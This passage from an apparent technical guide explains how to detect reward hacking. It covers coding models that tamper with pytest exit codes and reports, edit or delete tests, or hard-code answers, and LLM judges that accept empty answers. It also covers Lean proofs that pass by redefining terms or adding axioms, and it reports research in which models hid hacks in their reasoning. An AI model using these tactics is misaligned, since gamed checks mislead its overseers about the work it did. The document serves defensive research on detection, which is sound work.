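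An exploit that does all the computation runs at normal speed. The model in *Kevin* copied the reference implementation and passed with a speedup of 1.0. In another case, the model wrapped a broken kernel in code that switched to the reference implementation whenever the kernel failed, and this also ran at normal speed.

### Short honest answers and long exploits

Developers sometimes penalise length to make models cheaper to run, and this shortens honest answers too. If a new penalty halves the median length of honest answers, a threshold set at half the old median will flag about half of them. The baseline then has to come from correct solutions written after the penalty was introduced.

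Models can also game a length penalty. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model answered two questions in a row and lost reward according to the share of its reasoning that it spent on the second. The model padded its reasoning on the first question instead of shortening its reasoning on the second. With 100 tokens on each question, the penalty is 0.5, but increasing the first to 900 tokens reduces it to 0.1. A developer who builds length into the reward should therefore expect length to become less useful as a signal.

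Memorised solutions cause false alarms on several measures. A model that has seen a problem before may write a short proof with almost no reasoning, and TRACE would give it a high score because the model can pass even when its reasoning is cut off at the earliest point. The checks used for leaked solutions can help identify these cases.

Exploits can also be longer than honest solutions. A lookup table grows with every test it covers, and the models in Helff and colleagues' logic task listed labels when a short rule would have been enough. Wang, Joshi and colleagues print one program from their experiment that rewarded the word "else". It consists largely of nested if-else blocks and is far longer than the task seems to need. A developer can catch some of these exploits by flagging answers that are unusually long for their problem as well as unusually short ones, though this will also flag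 more code that is honest but clumsy.

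## How are edits to tests and test harnesses found?

An edit to the tests is direct evidence of tampering, unlike an unusual length or running time. Comparing the test file before and after the run would expose solution D from the earlier example, but it would miss tampering that leaves the test files alone, some of which changes no protected file at all. Many honest solutions also edit tests because the task requires it.

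### What tampering can change

A test harness collects the tests, runs them, compares each result with the expected one, reports the outcome and ends with an exit code. Tampering can interfere with any of these steps.

| What changes | Effect | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | The answer faces weaker tests, or none | Compare the files with the originals, or rerun with the originals |
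| The function that runs the tests | Some tests never run | Compare the tests that ran with a list stored elsewhere |
| The comparison of results | A wrong value counts as equal to the right one | Convert the value to plain text and compare it outside the answer's control |
| The exit status | The run ends as a success before any failure registers | Require a returned value for every test |
| The reported output | Failed tests appear as passes | Work out the verdict from the returned values and ignore the report |

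Test files here include sample data, expected outputs and markers that make the harness skip a test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes edits to any of these as tampering with the test oracle, meaning whatever decides which results are correct, and treats changes to the harness separately. It also warns that some projects skip tests for legitimate reasons, for example on systems that can't run them. A missing test is therefore a reason to check the settings, but it doesn't by itself prove an exploit.

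Many harnesses run the answer and its tests in the same process, so the answer can change the comparison, the exit status or the reported output. The minimal textbook harness described earlier reads only the exit code, so it would accept any program that ends the test process with a 0. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied these three kinds of tampering under pytest, a popular Python test framework. They first trained four open models on documents about how test environments work, then applied reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard competition problems.

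For all four models, the pass rate under pytest rose above the pass rate under a stricter check, and the three kinds of tampering accounted for most of the difference. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly changed the exit status, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed the reported output. A developer who checked for only one kind of tampering would have missed most of the tampering by at least one model.

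Changes to the reported output may also be the easiest for a human reader to overlook. Hu and colleagues gave other models accepted answers as references. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its answers when the references came from the model that changed the reports, and in 18.6% when they came from one that changed the exit status. They suggest the difference arises because the reporting files look like reusable test code, while a bare exit command looks unrelated to the problem.

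A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for checking what the code does. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning hid or disguised nearly all of the confirmed hacks, compared with about 30% for the two Qwen models. The audit checklist in *TestJack* (2026) uses signs of intent in a transcript only as supporting evidence. It rates confirmed tampering with the harness as critical and hard-coded answers as high, one level lower.

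### Comparing files

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different hash. A developer can detect edits by comparing the hashes of all protected files before the model starts and after it finishes. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks, checks the grading program in a similar way, by comparing its hash with that of the official release.

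A different hash proves that the file changed, but not that the model changed it. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small coding agent, found identical changes to the build settings in about 200 of the 220 submissions for one group of tasks. The container's setup made these changes, so a baseline taken from the original project would have raised roughly 200 false alarms. It's better to take the baseline when the model gets control.

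Matching hashes on the original files don't rule out tampering, so the check must also cover added and deleted files. The reporting changes that Hu and colleagues studied come from an extra file that pytest loads automatically, so every original file keeps its hash. A background process could also change a file after the second hash but before the tests run, which is presumably why Heiner and colleagues stop leftover processes before grading. They also don't rely on the project's own settings for Git, the tool that usually lists changes, because a model could change those settings to hide its edits.

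### Logging writes

The operating system can also log each write as it happens. The harness can then flag any write to a file that isn't on a list of those the model may change. Unlike a pair of hashes, the log shows the order of edits and includes those the model later reversed. It is trustworthy only if the model can't stop the logging or alter the log.

A logged write proves that the edit took place, but not that it affected the score. Ordinary tools also write caches and temporary files, so flagging every write outside a short list of permitted places will produce many false alarms. Searching a log for suspicious names produces them too. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a series of small software tasks and searched 807 records for any mention of the hidden tests. The search found six matches, none of which was a real read. Three came from a test that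 an agent had written and happened to call `test_step3`.

The more serious gap is tampering that happens in memory. A solution can end the test process early or return an object that compares as equal to everything. The code that does this is in the solution file, which the model is supposed to edit, so the log of file edits looks normal.

### Rerunning in a clean copy

To check whether a passing answer depended on edited tests, a developer can copy only the permitted files into a fresh version of the project with the original tests and harness, then run the answer again. If it still passes, the pass didn't depend on edited tests, changed settings or leftover processes. If it now fails, something in the old environment made the difference, which could be tampering or just a library the model had installed.

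Unlike hashes and logs, a clean rerun can also remove the benefit of tampering. If the reward comes from the clean run, the model gains nothing by rewriting the tests, although the developer still has to compare the files to learn that it tried.

The copy has to be complete, however. In the SWE-bench setup that Kim and colleagues describe, the harness discards the model's edits to any file that the hidden tests will replace. It keeps edits to other existing test files, even though those files may contain tests that count towards the score. A model could therefore break an old feature and weaken the test that would have revealed it.

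A clean copy of the tests also doesn't protect against tampering inside the solution file, because that tampering is submitted with the answer. If the tests run in the same process as the answer, the answer's code can still interfere with the comparison or the exit status.

### Keeping the answer away from its tests

The strongest of these checks runs the answer in a separate process that can't reach the code deciding whether the answer passed. Hu and colleagues' stricter check works this way and doesn't need pytest. It loads the answer in an isolated process, calls the required function on the same test inputs, converts each returned value to text and compares that text with the expected text.

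This stops each kind of tampering for a different reason. A program that exits early returns no value, which counts as a failure. An object built to equal everything doesn't help, because the check compares text and never uses the object's own equality test. The extra reporting files never load. In a production system, it would also make sense to keep the expected values where the answer's code can't read them.

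A pass under this check proves only that the answer returned the right values for the tested inputs, so the lookup table in solution C would also pass. In the experiment, the Qwen models passed this stricter check on some problems, but mainly by hard-coding the test cases.

A failure isn't conclusive either, because an honest answer can fail for reasons unrelated to tampering. Hu and colleagues therefore count a hack as confirmed only if all three of these conditions hold:

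- a search of the code finds one of the known kinds of tampering;
- the answer passes under pytest;
- the answer fails the stricter check.

The code search alone isn't enough, because the suspicious code might never run, or the solution might be correct without it. The rule avoids many false accusations but can't confirm kinds of tampering that aren't on the list. For a developer looking for new exploits, the most interesting answers are probably those that pass the ordinary harness, fail the stricter one, and contain no known tampering.

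This separation is easiest when the task is to write one function. The tests of a large project usually load the project's code directly and call many parts of it, so running the two in separate processes may mean rewriting the tests. Heiner and colleagues grade inside the model's own container and rely on other precautions, such as adding the grading criteria only after the model has finished.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Checks limited to a task's own files can miss such activity completely, so monitoring also has to cover network connections and any services that separate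 runs share.

### Edits that the task requires

Programmers often change tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 23% of the changes coding agents submitted to the projects in its sample added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other changes. The share can be much higher when a task asks for tests. In Dhuri's main experiment, agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps (88%), so a rule that treated every test edit as tampering would have flagged all 445.

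Dhuri also used a narrower screen, which flagged a step if the agent had removed an assertion (a line that checks a result) from an existing test, told the harness to skip a test, or produced a version of the project that passed its tests while the original tests failed. This reduced the flags from 445 to 45. All 45 involved removed assertions, 101 lines in total. The agent's version never passed while the original tests failed, so there was no sign that an edit had turned a failure into a pass.

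The last of those conditions is the most useful, because it looks at what the edit did to the result:

| With the model's tests | With the original tests | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | The edits weren't needed for the pass |
| pass | fail | The edits may have turned a failure into a pass |
| fail | pass | The model's own tests may be wrong, or stricter |
| fail | fail | There is no pass to explain |

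The harness in *EvilGenie* flags any change to the test script or the file of test cases. On 145 clearly specified problems, it never flagged OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in about half a dozen runs and rewrote it in one. These edits weren't needed, since all of the solutions were correct and the one submitted with the rewritten script passed the original. The deletions were apparently just cleanup. Codex and Claude Code hard-coded test cases in a few runs without changing the test files.

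The rule needs one correction, because a task can make an old test obsolete. Kim and colleagues describe a repair to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. An old test checked that taking the minimum of no numbers raised an error, but the correct repair makes the function return infinity. Any correct solution therefore fails the old test, so a model is right to update it.

Scoring should use the original tests that still apply, plus hidden tests of the new behaviour. If a reference solution exists, the developer can run it against the original tests and drop those it fails. Suppose a project has 40 tests, the required change makes 2 obsolete, and the developer has written 3 hidden ones, which leaves 41 for scoring. If a model rewrites the 2 obsolete tests and passes all 41, its edits were legitimate. If it also weakens a third test and fails the original version of that test, the third edit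 turned a failure into a pass.

The hidden tests matter because the old tests can't check features added later, and a model's own tests are weak evidence. In 11 of 36 steps in Dhuri's experiment, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, but a rules file in the project had led it to add a requirement that wasn't in the task, so this was a misunderstanding and not tampering.

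Even an edit that turns a failure into a pass can be an honest mistake. Kim and colleagues found about five borderline cases in which a model changed an expected value to match its own incorrect solution. The new test was as strict as the old one, so the model may have misunderstood the task. An edit that removes an assertion or makes the test accept a wider range of results is better evidence of an exploit.

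Broad rules produce false alarms that take a lot of time to review. Kim and colleagues searched 2,499 runs for suspicious commands, edits to tests and claims of success. They flagged 546 runs, but a language model acting as judge confirmed only 31 (5.7%). They write in one caption that no attempt succeeded, but they describe the hack in their worked example as effective. In that run, the model was flagged for fetching the official fix from the internet, and it submitted essentially the same change. It edited no tests, so a check for test edits would have missed the hack.

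### Planting weaknesses on purpose

A log of file access can also record reads, so it can catch a model that opens a planted solution file. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced this approach, which adds a layer of planted weaknesses between the model and an existing task. Each weakness has a rule that returns 1 if an action exploits that weakness and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to judge the run.

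Roth and colleagues used 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the models a simulated file system. They tested 12 models, with five runs in every environment. Each run consisted of three games, and they counted it as hacked if the model used a planted weakness in any of them.

| Planted weakness | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
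| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| File containing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| File that adds text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The average over the four types was 17.2%. Writing to the opponent's file is the closest of the four to tampering, and 11 of the 12 models did it in fewer than 6% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 31.4%.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 realistic tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Each task has an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and a program records any access to these files. The experiment covered five models and five levels of warning. Three of the levels were no warning at all, a general instruction to avoid any vulnerability, and an explicit instruction not to read the folder:

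| Model | No warning | General warning | Folder forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but this could be chance because each setting had fewer than 90 runs. The general warning is probably the most realistic setting, since a developer who knew about a weakness would normally remove it.

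The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. A note in the folder describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them, so some models may just have been exploring. Half of the first hacks under the general warning came in the first quarter of the run, when a model would normally look around. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, admitted this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

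The flag also proves only that the model accessed the file. A model that reads the file might not use it, and one that copies the reference solution gives a correct answer, as with the leaked solutions discussed earlier. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* presents its rates as lower bounds because it can't detect hacks that nobody planted, but they are lower bounds only if every access counts as a hack.

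### Do planted weaknesses predict natural ones?

The evidence so far suggests that a model's hack rate on one kind of weakness poorly predicts its rate on another. In the text games, Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution in 56.3% of runs but never wrote to the opponent's file. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also compares four of its models on two other benchmarks, with 100 samples each. All four hacked 78–100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and only a hack can pass, but at most 2% on *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

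This comparison is weaker than it looks because, if four models all hack in 0 to 2 cases out of 100, their order on *EvilGenie* is mostly chance. ImpossibleBench and *EvilGenie* are also artificial, since they were designed to make hacking possible or even necessary. A proper test would compare how often models exploit planted and accidental weaknesses in the same training run, which neither project did.

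Some broader patterns may carry over better than the rates. Both projects found more hacking on harder tasks. This fits the evidence from training, where exploits compete least with correct solutions on problems that a model can't solve. Roth and colleagues also found that a model that had hacked once in a series of games almost always hacked again.

Developers can also use planted weaknesses to measure how many known hacks another detector catches, because they know which runs exploited them. This works even if the planted weaknesses don't predict natural behaviour. If 50 runs read a hidden solution and a monitor flags 30 of them, the monitor catches 60% of hacks of that kind. But the folder and the solution files can't be used to measure how well a detector finds changes to the tests, because the hack in both cases is reading. To measure that, a developer would have to plant something worth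 editing, such as a writable copy of the test script that the harness uses, and keep the original tests for scoring.

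## How do wrong answers pass checkers in mathematics?

A mathematics problem usually has no test file for a model to edit, so most wrong answers pass because of something the checker doesn't cover. Final-answer checkers ignore the reasoning, and Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

### Right numbers from wrong reasoning

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies cases in which a four-billion-parameter model gave a correct answer with faulty reasoning. Some errors don't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for |x|. Others are unchecked steps that happen to be safe, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when x turns out to be 2. On x² = 2x, the same habit would lose the solution x = 0. Some unsound methods give the right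 number by coincidence. In a "miracle step", the reasoning breaks down and the correct expression then appears with no derivation. Miracle steps are probably the most useful kind for a developer looking for exploits, because the answer must have come from somewhere other than the written reasoning, perhaps memory or a guess.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives similar examples. One response to a problem from the AIME, an American competition, has no intermediate calculations. Another assumes three values of a function without giving a reason. On harder problems, general-purpose models made such jumps and logical errors more often than models specialised in mathematics.

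Both papers call a correct final answer reached through flawed reasoning a false positive, although accepting one is an error only if the task requires valid reasoning. *PRIME* (2026) tests verifiers against that stricter standard. In one of its examples, a flawed derivation ends in 2π × 2 = 4π, which happens to match the reference answer.

### Lucky guesses

Guessing works best when few answers are possible. Suppose a model can solve a share s of the problems and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. The share of its passes that come from guesses is

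$$\frac{(1-s)/k}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

If a model solves 10% of problems and guesses uniformly at random on the rest, correct guesses make up 82% of its passes on yes/no questions and 69% on questions with four options. On AIME problems, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the share is only 0.9%.

A lucky guess becomes an exploit if the same guess works on many problems. Suppose C is correct on 40% of the questions and the model passes only 30%. Always answering C would raise its reward, and by Li and colleagues' rough rule, C should become more common in its answers. A developer can look for this by comparing how often each option appears in the model's answers and in the answer key.

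### Faults in reading the answer

A rule-based checker can make mistakes when extracting the answer. If it searches the whole response for the reference number, it will accept a response that mentions the number in passing. If it accepts any of several boxed answers, it rewards a model for listing candidates.

Well-built rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. Cai and colleagues tested one on 500 answers to competition problems from MATH500. It accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones, including 0.028672 where the reference was the equal fraction 448/15625. On a more varied set of questions in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one rule-based checker recognised only 47% of the right answers and another 58%.

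Not every rule-based checker is this strict. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several by hand and found two with higher rates of both kinds of error. It chose a direct text comparison followed by a checker called Math-Verify, but warns that Math-Verify can still go wrong on unusual formatting or problems with several answers.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers often use a language model to judge equivalence because it can recognise correct answers that rules miss, but it also accepts far more wrong ones than rules do. On the same 500 problems, Cai and colleagues' model judge accepted 168 wrong answers and still rejected 81 right ones. The 168 are 33.6% of all the answers, so the judge must have accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. In one case, the correct answer was −50, but the judge passed a response that had miscopied the problem and ended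 in a row of empty answer boxes.

Gupta and Joshi collect worse results for judges that receive a single symbol, or a stock opening with no solution after it:

| Judge | Average share of such answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

Gupta and Joshi report an attack that searches a judge's likely outputs for text that makes it accept an answer. Under this attack, judges accepted more than 90% of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound, since more realistic additions to an answer worked 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges based on Llama, and at most 23% of the time on those based on Qwen or Gemma.

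Some verifiers output only a score instead of a written judgement, and simple patterns fool them much less. One of these verifiers, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in a test with artificially corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

A model judge can still accept wrong answers that a strict rule-based checker has rejected, if the judge reviews every rejection. An empty answer, for example, fails the first check and goes to the judge. A developer can measure this weakness with little effort by sending the judge empty and generic answers before training and again at intervals. Any answer the judge accepts is an error, and no expert is needed to identify it. A low acceptance rate is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because a fixed list of test phrases will miss others that the model being trained might discover.

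### The layers of a Lean proof

Several layers, rather than a match to a single number, decide whether a Lean proof passes. The statement sets the claim, and the surrounding file supplies the definitions, notation and assumptions that give the statement its meaning. The front end translates the text into formal terms. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that in Lean a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. The kernel therefore checks that the term has the right type. The proof may also rest on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof.

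The nine cheating patterns behind the surge in Meituan's training run fit into these layers as follows:

| Layer | Cheating patterns |
|---|---|
| Statement | Replace the claim with a trivial one under the same name |
| Surrounding file | Add a contradictory assumption through a global variable; redefine a background concept; add a local rule that changes what a symbol means; change a definition the problem depends on |
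| Front end | Stop compilation before the theorem; alter the syntax or the translation; switch off safety checks to allow circular reasoning |
| Kernel | None |
| Axioms | Add an unproved assumption and derive the theorem from it |

A proof can pass a checker by changing the definitions that a theorem relies on. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* illustrates this with a Putnam problem about a non-empty set of positive integers. Whenever n is in the set, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, and the problem is to decide whether the set must contain every positive integer. One example assumes that the file stores the number 2025 under the name `year`, and the exploit changes that value to 15. The difference is then zero, which every positive integer divides, so the theorem becomes trivial. Another example redefines divisibility so that every number divides every other. The theorem's text is unchanged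 in both cases, so a check that compares only the text doesn't detect the exploit.

None of the nine exploits requires a flaw in Lean's kernel. Some give the kernel an easier claim or an extra assumption, one hides errors, and one stops Lean before it reaches the theorem.

### Comparing syntax trees

Meituan's repaired verifier builds one syntax tree from the original problem and another from the model's answer, then compares them strictly. Each tree contains the file's commands in order and each theorem's name, assumptions, claim and proof.

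Comparing the answer's tree with the problem's catches changes that a text search misses. If an answer stops compilation early and puts the real theorem afterwards, a text search still finds the theorem, but the tree shows a stop command that wasn't in the original. A changed definition, a new global variable or a new axiom also shows up as a part with no counterpart in the problem.

The comparison has to allow helper lemmas and some axioms. When Meituan's model works through a long proof, the system saves space by omitting the proofs of lemmas the model has already proved and showing them as axioms. The model may use these axioms but not add its own, so the checker has to distinguish the axioms that were there at the start from any the model added. A strict rule will also reject some harmless work, such as new notation that only shortens the proof.

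The tree describes the text before Lean translates it, so it can't reveal a bug in the translation. In the `apply?` proofs from DeepSeek's small model, the tree would have shown an ordinary command inside an unchanged theorem.

### Axiom listings

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through other results. Lean's reference manual describes seven standard axioms, but strict harnesses usually allow only three: that equivalent statements are equal, that related elements become equal in a quotient, and that an element can be chosen from any non-empty type. If a proof uses the placeholder `sorry`, the command also lists an axiom called `sorryAx`, even if Lean's warning has disappeared.

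The listing also shows the use of `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a claim by compiling and running a calculation. A proof that uses it depends on the whole compiler, not just the small kernel. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`, and they recommend banning or restricting the tactic.

But a theorem can have a clean axiom listing and still be the wrong theorem. A trivial theorem with the same name needs no suspicious axioms, and neither does a proof that relies on redefined divisibility. The listing can also miss a false theorem that a program inserted without kernel checking, because Lean records it as a theorem, not an axiom. *AXLE* (2026) gives an example from the online Lean tools it describes. Their proof check assumes that every declaration went through the kernel, so it accepts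 a declaration of `False` that didn't.

### lean4checker and comparator

A program called lean4checker closes that gap by running the compiled declarations through the kernel again from a clean state, so it rejects the false declaration in the *AXLE* example. But it checks only that the declarations are sound, not whether they include the theorem the problem asked for. Passing lean4checker also doesn't rule out `sorry` or extra axioms, so Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*, asked one Lean project whether it searched for those too.

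According to Lean's reference manual, lean4checker reads compiled files without validating their format, so an attacker could craft a malformed file to fool it. A harness can avoid this by accepting only source code from the model and compiling it elsewhere. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures, does this and then runs SafeVerify, a tool adapted from lean4checker. SafeVerify also checks that the target theorem is present with the right name and formal statement, and that it uses only the three permitted axioms.

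In May 2025, soon after Lean users found the bad DeepSeek proofs, Rute (2025) asked for a secure tool that would trace axioms and compare theorem statements, and that might reject a few unusual but valid proofs but would never accept an invalid one. The organisation that develops Lean has since released such a tool, called comparator. A developer gives it a trusted "challenge" file, which contains the statement, and the model's "solution" file, along with the names of the theorems to check and the permitted axioms.

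*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how Comparator checks a solution. Comparator compiles each file in an isolated sandbox and checks that the solution proves the identical statement using only the permitted axioms. It then runs the whole solution through the kernel again, ignoring results from the model's own compilation. In this benchmark, the model works in a separate container, so changes to its copy of Lean don't affect the final check.

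Comparing statements after translation catches tricks that change a statement's meaning but not its text. A hidden global assumption becomes an extra condition in the formal statement, and altered notation translates into different terms. The comparison must also include definitions, because a statement that mentions `year` looks the same whether `year` is defined as 2025 or 15.

| Problem | Axiom listing | lean4checker | Comparator |
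|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` or an added axiom | catches | misses | catches |
| A theorem inserted without kernel checking | misses | catches | catches |
| An easier statement under the same name | misses | misses | catches |
| A mistake in the original statement | misses | misses | misses |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also say that comparator doesn't address the `apply?` bug. This seems too pessimistic. The bug made Lean drop the theorem, so comparator would find no theorem in the solution to match with the challenge. Comparator still depends on the kernel, its own code and its sandbox. According to the description on ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* page, nobody has independently tested its resistance to malicious input.

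Language models are a poor substitute for these tools. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the correct proof higher in 70.1% of pairs. When it had to compare the two proofs directly and pick the correct one whichever came first, it succeeded in 59.8%. The paper describes rewards from proof checkers as perfectly accurate and free of reward hacking, which is too strong given what happened in Meituan's training run.

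### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

No proof checker can catch a bad translation of the problem, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors by running automatic checks on the problem statements in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and a program could certify the defect in 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample. Half of the 398 were unsound axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

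These figures aren't error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and many of the other findings are only warnings. When a language model reviewed the 427 findings for ProverBench, it dismissed 150 as false alarms.

Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero also gives zero. One problem from the FormalMath benchmark shows the effect. It defines two sets, with a and b running over the positive whole numbers:

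$$M=\{a^2+1\},\qquad N=\{b^2-4b+5\}$$

The problem asks for a proof that the set N contains every element of M and at least one other. In ordinary arithmetic, M starts 2, 5, 10 and N starts 1, 2, 5, 10, so the claim is true. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so when b is 1, 2 or 3, the subtraction in the formula for N gives zero instead of a negative number, and the formula gives 5. N then starts 5, 10, 17 and lacks 2, which is in M, so the formal claim is false.

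Provers mostly fail on problems whose statements are false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements of 20 provably defective problems on which two provers had solved nothing. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. False statements are still dangerous in training, because only an exploit can pass them, and GRPO gives a pass the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group. They can also be used to test the verifier. If a program has certified a counterexample to a statement, any pass on that problem means the verifier is broken, and nobody has to read the proof.

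A statement that is too easy does more damage, since a valid proof of it passes every check. One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, was about an infinite word that repeats with a smallest period N. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But zero is below N, and it always counts as a period because shifting a word by zero places doesn't change it. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, so anything can be proved from them. An AI prover called Aristotle also "solved" one of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős because the Lean statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared.

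Benchmarks often mark an unsolved theorem with `sorry`, which lets later code use the theorem as if it had been proved. A prover could exploit this by citing the theorem in a proof of that same theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which declares the statement without letting later code use it.

### Reading the statement first

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, describe about 500 hours of work with an AI agent to formalise part of statistical learning theory in Lean. They found three wrong statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own review:

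- A bound assumed control over how fast a "covering number" grows. This is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a set. The stated condition guarantees that the number is finite for every radius, but it could still jump from ten to a million when the radius halves.
- A claim that at least one of two conditions holds was false for some values of the parameters.
- A rectangle served as an upper bound on the area under a curve. This works if the curve only falls from the rectangle's starting height, but this curve could also rise.

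Zhang and colleagues introduce these cases as examples of the failure they consider most dangerous, a successful proof of a false statement. But the agent kept reporting `sorry` in all three, so it hadn't proved the statements. The cases are better evidence of how long a wrong statement can go unnoticed. The agent responded to its failures by proposing more and more drastic rewrites, and only a human who built counterexamples found the real problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend reviewing every statement before trying to prove it, and checking it again if the prover keeps failing.

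The same order makes sense for an accepted proof, with the statement first, because the proof is irrelevant if the statement is wrong. The statement is also usually much shorter than the proof, and it is the main thing left to check once a strict tool has checked the proof. A reviewer can write down what the problem requires before looking at the Lean version, then compare each condition and the conclusion. Trying small values also helps. Setting a = 1 in the FormalMath example gives 2, and working out the first few members of N in Lean's arithmetic shows that 2 is missing. For the CombiBench problem, the reviewer could look for a word that satisfies all the assumptions and would find none.

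Language models can help choose which statements to review. On a test set of 92 problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. Meituan's pipeline uses the votes of two models to decide whether a Lean statement matches the original problem. The reported 100% success rate in translating one half of miniF2F comes from the same kind of model check that filtered the training data, so it is weak evidence that every translation is correct.

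## What does a gap between reward tests and held-out checks show?

Solution B, the program from the earlier example with an ordinary bug, edits no test files, runs at normal speed and looks like an honest attempt. Running it on more tests is the obvious way to catch it. The held-out gap measures how much the results of these extra checks differ from the results of the reward tests across a whole set of answers. The difference can come from exploits, ordinary bugs or faults in the held-out checks.

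### Two verdicts on the same answer

Suppose a trained model writes 1,000 answers to programming problems, and a developer runs each one through both sets of tests:

| | Pass held-out checks | Fail held-out checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass reward tests | 470 | 90 |
| Fail reward tests | 10 | 430 |

The pass rate is 56% under the reward tests and 48% under the held-out checks, so the held-out gap is 8 points. The answers to investigate are the 90 that pass only the reward tests, or 9% of the total. The gap is 8 points rather than 9 because another 10 answers pass only the held-out checks, which can happen when those checks don't repeat the reward tests. It therefore makes sense to report the 9% as well as the gap.

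The held-out gap compares the results of the reward tests and the held-out checks on the same answers, so a change of problems can't cause it. A drop in the pass rate on new problems is different. If a model passes 80% of its training problems but only 60% of new ones, the new problems may be harder, or the model may have memorised solutions to the old ones, and every accepted answer could still be correct.

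### Is the rise real?

Suppose that before training, 7% of 1,000 answers passed only the reward tests. The share has risen by 2 points, and the standard error of that rise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{1000} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +4.4 points, so the rise could easily be chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting a true rise of 2 points, the developer would need about 2,900 answers from each model.

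As with pass rates, repeated attempts at the same problem leave more uncertainty here than the same number of attempts at different problems. With eight attempts at each of 125 problems, the standard error could be as high as 3.4 points. Giving both models the same problems helps, because the developer can then calculate the change for each problem and estimate the standard error from how much those changes vary.

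The sampling settings must also match. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models hacked in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next token, but in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. A developer who changed the temperature between checkpoints could mistake that difference for an effect of training.

A real rise still wouldn't prove that an exploit is spreading, because accepted errors can become more common overall while making up a smaller share of accepted answers. For example, if the pass rate had risen from 50% to 75%, the share of accepted answers that fail the held-out checks would have fallen from 14% to 12%.

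### The MBPP experiment

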